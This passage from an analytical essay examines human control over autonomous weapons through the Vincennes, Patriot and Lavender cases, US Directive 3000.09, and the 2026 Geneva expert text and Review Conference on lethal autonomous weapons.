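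The tracing condition is easier to meet. Rogers knew that a captain answers for his ship's missiles, and he could have learned what his consoles could show him. It would therefore have been fair to hold him responsible, even though control of the ship's weapons was poor. Advocates of meaningful human control often hope it will guarantee responsibility, but the Vincennes already had a responsible person, and his superiors declined to hold him to account.

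Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. Captains had orders not to absorb a first attack, and the Vincennes responded to that reason very well. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a response to the relevant *moral* reasons. A navy must therefore first decide how much danger to airliners it may accept to protect its crews, which their theory does not specify.

A more useful rule would have needed to set specific duties. The judgements in the last column are estimates because nobody can rerun the engagement.

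| Duty | What was lacking in 1988 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The captain spent most of the available minutes fighting gunboats | Moderate, if another senior officer had been free to assess the aircraft |
| Displays | A visible sign that the aircraft was climbing | Large, because it would have contradicted the final reports |
| Training | A fully qualified air-defence coordinator, and practice in doubting an identification | Moderate |
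| Limits on place | Separation between the gun battle and a civil air route | Very large |
| Limits on target | A measurable condition that would have excluded the airliner | Large, but an enemy could exploit it |
| Authority to refuse | An obligation to check when someone objected | Large, if the check had included the altitude |

An order to fire only at military aircraft would not have saved Flight 655, because the crew believed they were firing at one. A limit on targets has to refer to something the crew or the computer can measure. A ban on shooting at any climbing aircraft that sends a civil code would have saved the flight, but an attacker who knew of the ban could have approached an American ship by climbing and sending a civil code.

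Authority to refuse needs similar care. The officer who said "possible COMAIR" was free to speak, and the captain acknowledged him. But the crew lacked a rule requiring them to respond to such a remark by checking height, transponder code and timetable before anyone turned the key. They had ample time to check, since looking at the consoles would have taken a few seconds.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

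The United States has its own standard. Under Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, the Pentagon must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander may exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although many news reports have said that it does.

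"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but the directive attaches specific requirements to it. The department must test a weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status. Lawyers must review it. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before development begins and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent.

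Weapons exempt from that senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised ones that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot would mostly qualify. The lack of time to deliberate when a missile is approaching is a poor reason to skip a review held years before the battle, though it is the usual argument for treating defensive systems leniently. A better reason is that armed forces have used these systems for decades and understand them well, although the Patriot shootings of 2003 count against that claim.

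The duties on design and testing still apply to the exempt weapons, but two of the earlier cases show that these duties are not enough without follow-up. The Army had in effect met a duty to test Patriot, because its trials had exposed the confusion that later led a Patriot battery to shoot down the Tornado. It also needed a duty to correct the problems the tests found, or at least to tell the crews about them. On the Gettysburg, the watch did not know that IFF was failing, twelve years after the Pentagon first required weapons to give their operators feedback on the system's status. That rule was sensible, but it did not ensure that a particular ship with new software complied.

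The Pentagon last reissued the directive in January 2023, and that version still appears to be in force. Congress has since required the department to report any change to it within 30 days. The political climate has changed more than the directive's text. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a 2025 national security strategy that promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, followed in January 2026 by a Pentagon memo on adopting AI faster. By contrast, a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into law. A statute would be harder for a future secretary of defense to change than a directive.

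### Command instead of control

Requiring a person to approve each shot could lead to the loss of a ship and its crew when a missile is seconds away. Defenders of meaningful human control usually reply that it does not require someone to approve each shot, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions support them. On this view, however, the important decisions come earlier, and some military writers think "control" is the wrong word for those decisions.

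Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposes "meaningful human command" in a 2023 chapter of that name. She starts from the advance care directive, in which patients decide which treatments doctors may give them if they later become unable to choose. Before a mission, with time to think and take advice, a commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous weapon may do and in which circumstances, and would accept responsibility for those actions. The weapon could then act faster than any person and still have the commander's authorisation.

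This approach suits a gun such as Phalanx, whose operator has almost no time to judge a target. It also places responsibility on someone with more power over the outcome than an operator who can only veto. But the comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while a commander would accept them for airline passengers who know nothing about the document.

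Orders that commanders give in advance can also be mistaken. Examples are the standing order about tracks from Iran and the Patriot standby rule that, by Hawley's account, backfired in 2003. Whoever writes such an order has to foresee unusual cases, and human override exists for the cases nobody foresaw. A commander's advance limits work best when someone can still stop the weapon if there is time.

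### Lavender

Other critics fear that a rule requiring human control would permit too much. Bode and Watts argue that decades of operating air-defence systems have accustomed militaries to a low standard, in which having a person at the console counts as control, however little that person understands. If a treaty required only a human in the process, a state could comply by having someone sign off.

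The hardest case for such a rule is an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used it in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for assassination. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 early in the war. By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

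The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack was lawful.

The two accounts agree that the database existed and that people took part in the decisions, but disagree on how much those people checked. The officers' accounts are detailed and critical of their own conduct, which makes them more credible, but the officers are anonymous, and no independent inquiry has compared their accounts with the army's records. A written duty to examine each target does not prove that officers carried it out.

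If the officers' figures are right and the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed some of the women and almost none of the wrongly listed men. The army may have wanted so short a check because of the workload. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same list would take 18 people a year. Proper scrutiny would have required a much larger staff or many fewer targets, so a serious rule would have slowed the bombing, and a commander under pressure to attack would have had a strong motive to evade it.

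Attackers already have a legal duty to verify their targets, which the legal scholar Sari (2026) divides into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one selected. Nobody could do all this in 20 seconds from a name and a score. The fourth part matters especially here because Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed suspects' homes, sometimes when the suspect was no longer inside. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual target, so verifying a name days earlier does not fulfill it.

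On the officers' account, the process failed the tracking condition badly, since evidence that a man was innocent would rarely have reached the person approving his death. It would have met the tracing condition, because commanders who accepted a known error rate of one in ten understood what the system did. There would then be no responsibility gap, and the commanders' conduct would be harder to excuse than that of a crew that mistakenly believes it is shooting at a missile.

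Even in the account given by Abraham's sources, Lavender recommended people to attack, officers approved the targets, and pilots dropped the bombs. A treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention would therefore not cover it. Yet Lavender is often described as an autonomous weapon. CIVICUS Lens, for instance, cites the 37,000 names in an article about "killer robots".

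### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks have been about such a treaty. In 2023 members of the convention instructed a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026.

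The wording on human control changed repeatedly, and none of the versions quoted here includes the word "meaningful". The drafts long used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which some participants wanted to strengthen, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Speakers who described the September text, including the American delegate, called its standard "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" may qualify only "judgment", which would help to explain why the United States could accept the phrase.

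In den Bosch summarised the result a few days later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise that control and judgment. People must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The text also includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Italy's delegate added that the control may be direct or indirect. That would allow a commander to exercise it through limits set in advance, much as Devitt proposes.

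The drafts had been more demanding. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summer version would have required a responsible human chain of command, limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates, and a way to deactivate it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states to keep this level of detail in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Panama complained after the adoption that practical guidance on applying human judgment and control was missing.

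Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Given the accidents described earlier, these are serious losses. The Gettysburg's IFF was unreliable, Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were a design decision, and inquiries could reconstruct what happened on the Vincennes only because its computers had kept a record.

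The text on accountability is also thin. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation had argued for keeping human control in the text because states would otherwise struggle to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime. France welcomed the passages on accountability but listed their practical application among the subjects the group had left for later, along with legal reviews of modified weapons and standards for testing. In most of the cases since 1988, accountability was not applied in practice.

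The group settled on a definition. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, in den Bosch said the decisive point was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He excluded from the definition weapons that attack a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, but not weapons that choose their own targets within a whole class. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

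A test of capability could cover more than the directive does. On in den Bosch's reading, Patriot might meet the definition in either mode, since it always remains capable of firing without an operator's approval. That would be an improvement, because crews can change the mode within moments. To keep the definition from bringing new obligations, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

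### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the start of the experts' March session and over 70 by the end. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's voting members, which was a majority of them.

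The positions going into the conference were far apart:

- **Russia** saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It regarded human control as important but wanted each state to choose its own form of it, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.
- **The United States** praised the September text and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, with states exchanging information voluntarily about their practice.
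- **The Red Cross** wanted a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.
- **Austria and other supporters of a treaty** wanted to start negotiating at once. Austria said that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the differences.

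Russia's argument has some merit, because a precise autonomous weapon might kill fewer bystanders than frightened soldiers would. But leaving each state to decide what human control means would have allowed every arrangement in the cases above, including the Iranian launcher that could fire without a signal from headquarters.

The Red Cross proposal is the most specific. It would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and tanks. It would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use, such as a bus carrying troops, which may be full of civilians an hour later. Air-defence systems would remain lawful. But the restriction would do little to prevent misidentification, because a system that had labelled a Tornado jet as a missile would treat it as a permitted target. Preventing such mistakes depends more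 on the provisions for reliability and testing, which the September text weakened.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the members replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

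Under the compromise, a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The members had never before agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons, but it took them more than a decade to get there, and the states most able to build such weapons have promised nothing.

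Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. The UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote, passed the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) in December 2025 by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. Human Rights Watch has pointed to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the convention. South Africa, which also wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks would deepen the divisions. A separate treaty could contain stricter rules on displays, testing and the power to refuse, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join it. If the talks stay in Geneva, those three will help write the rules, but any one of them can stop the rules from becoming binding in 2028.
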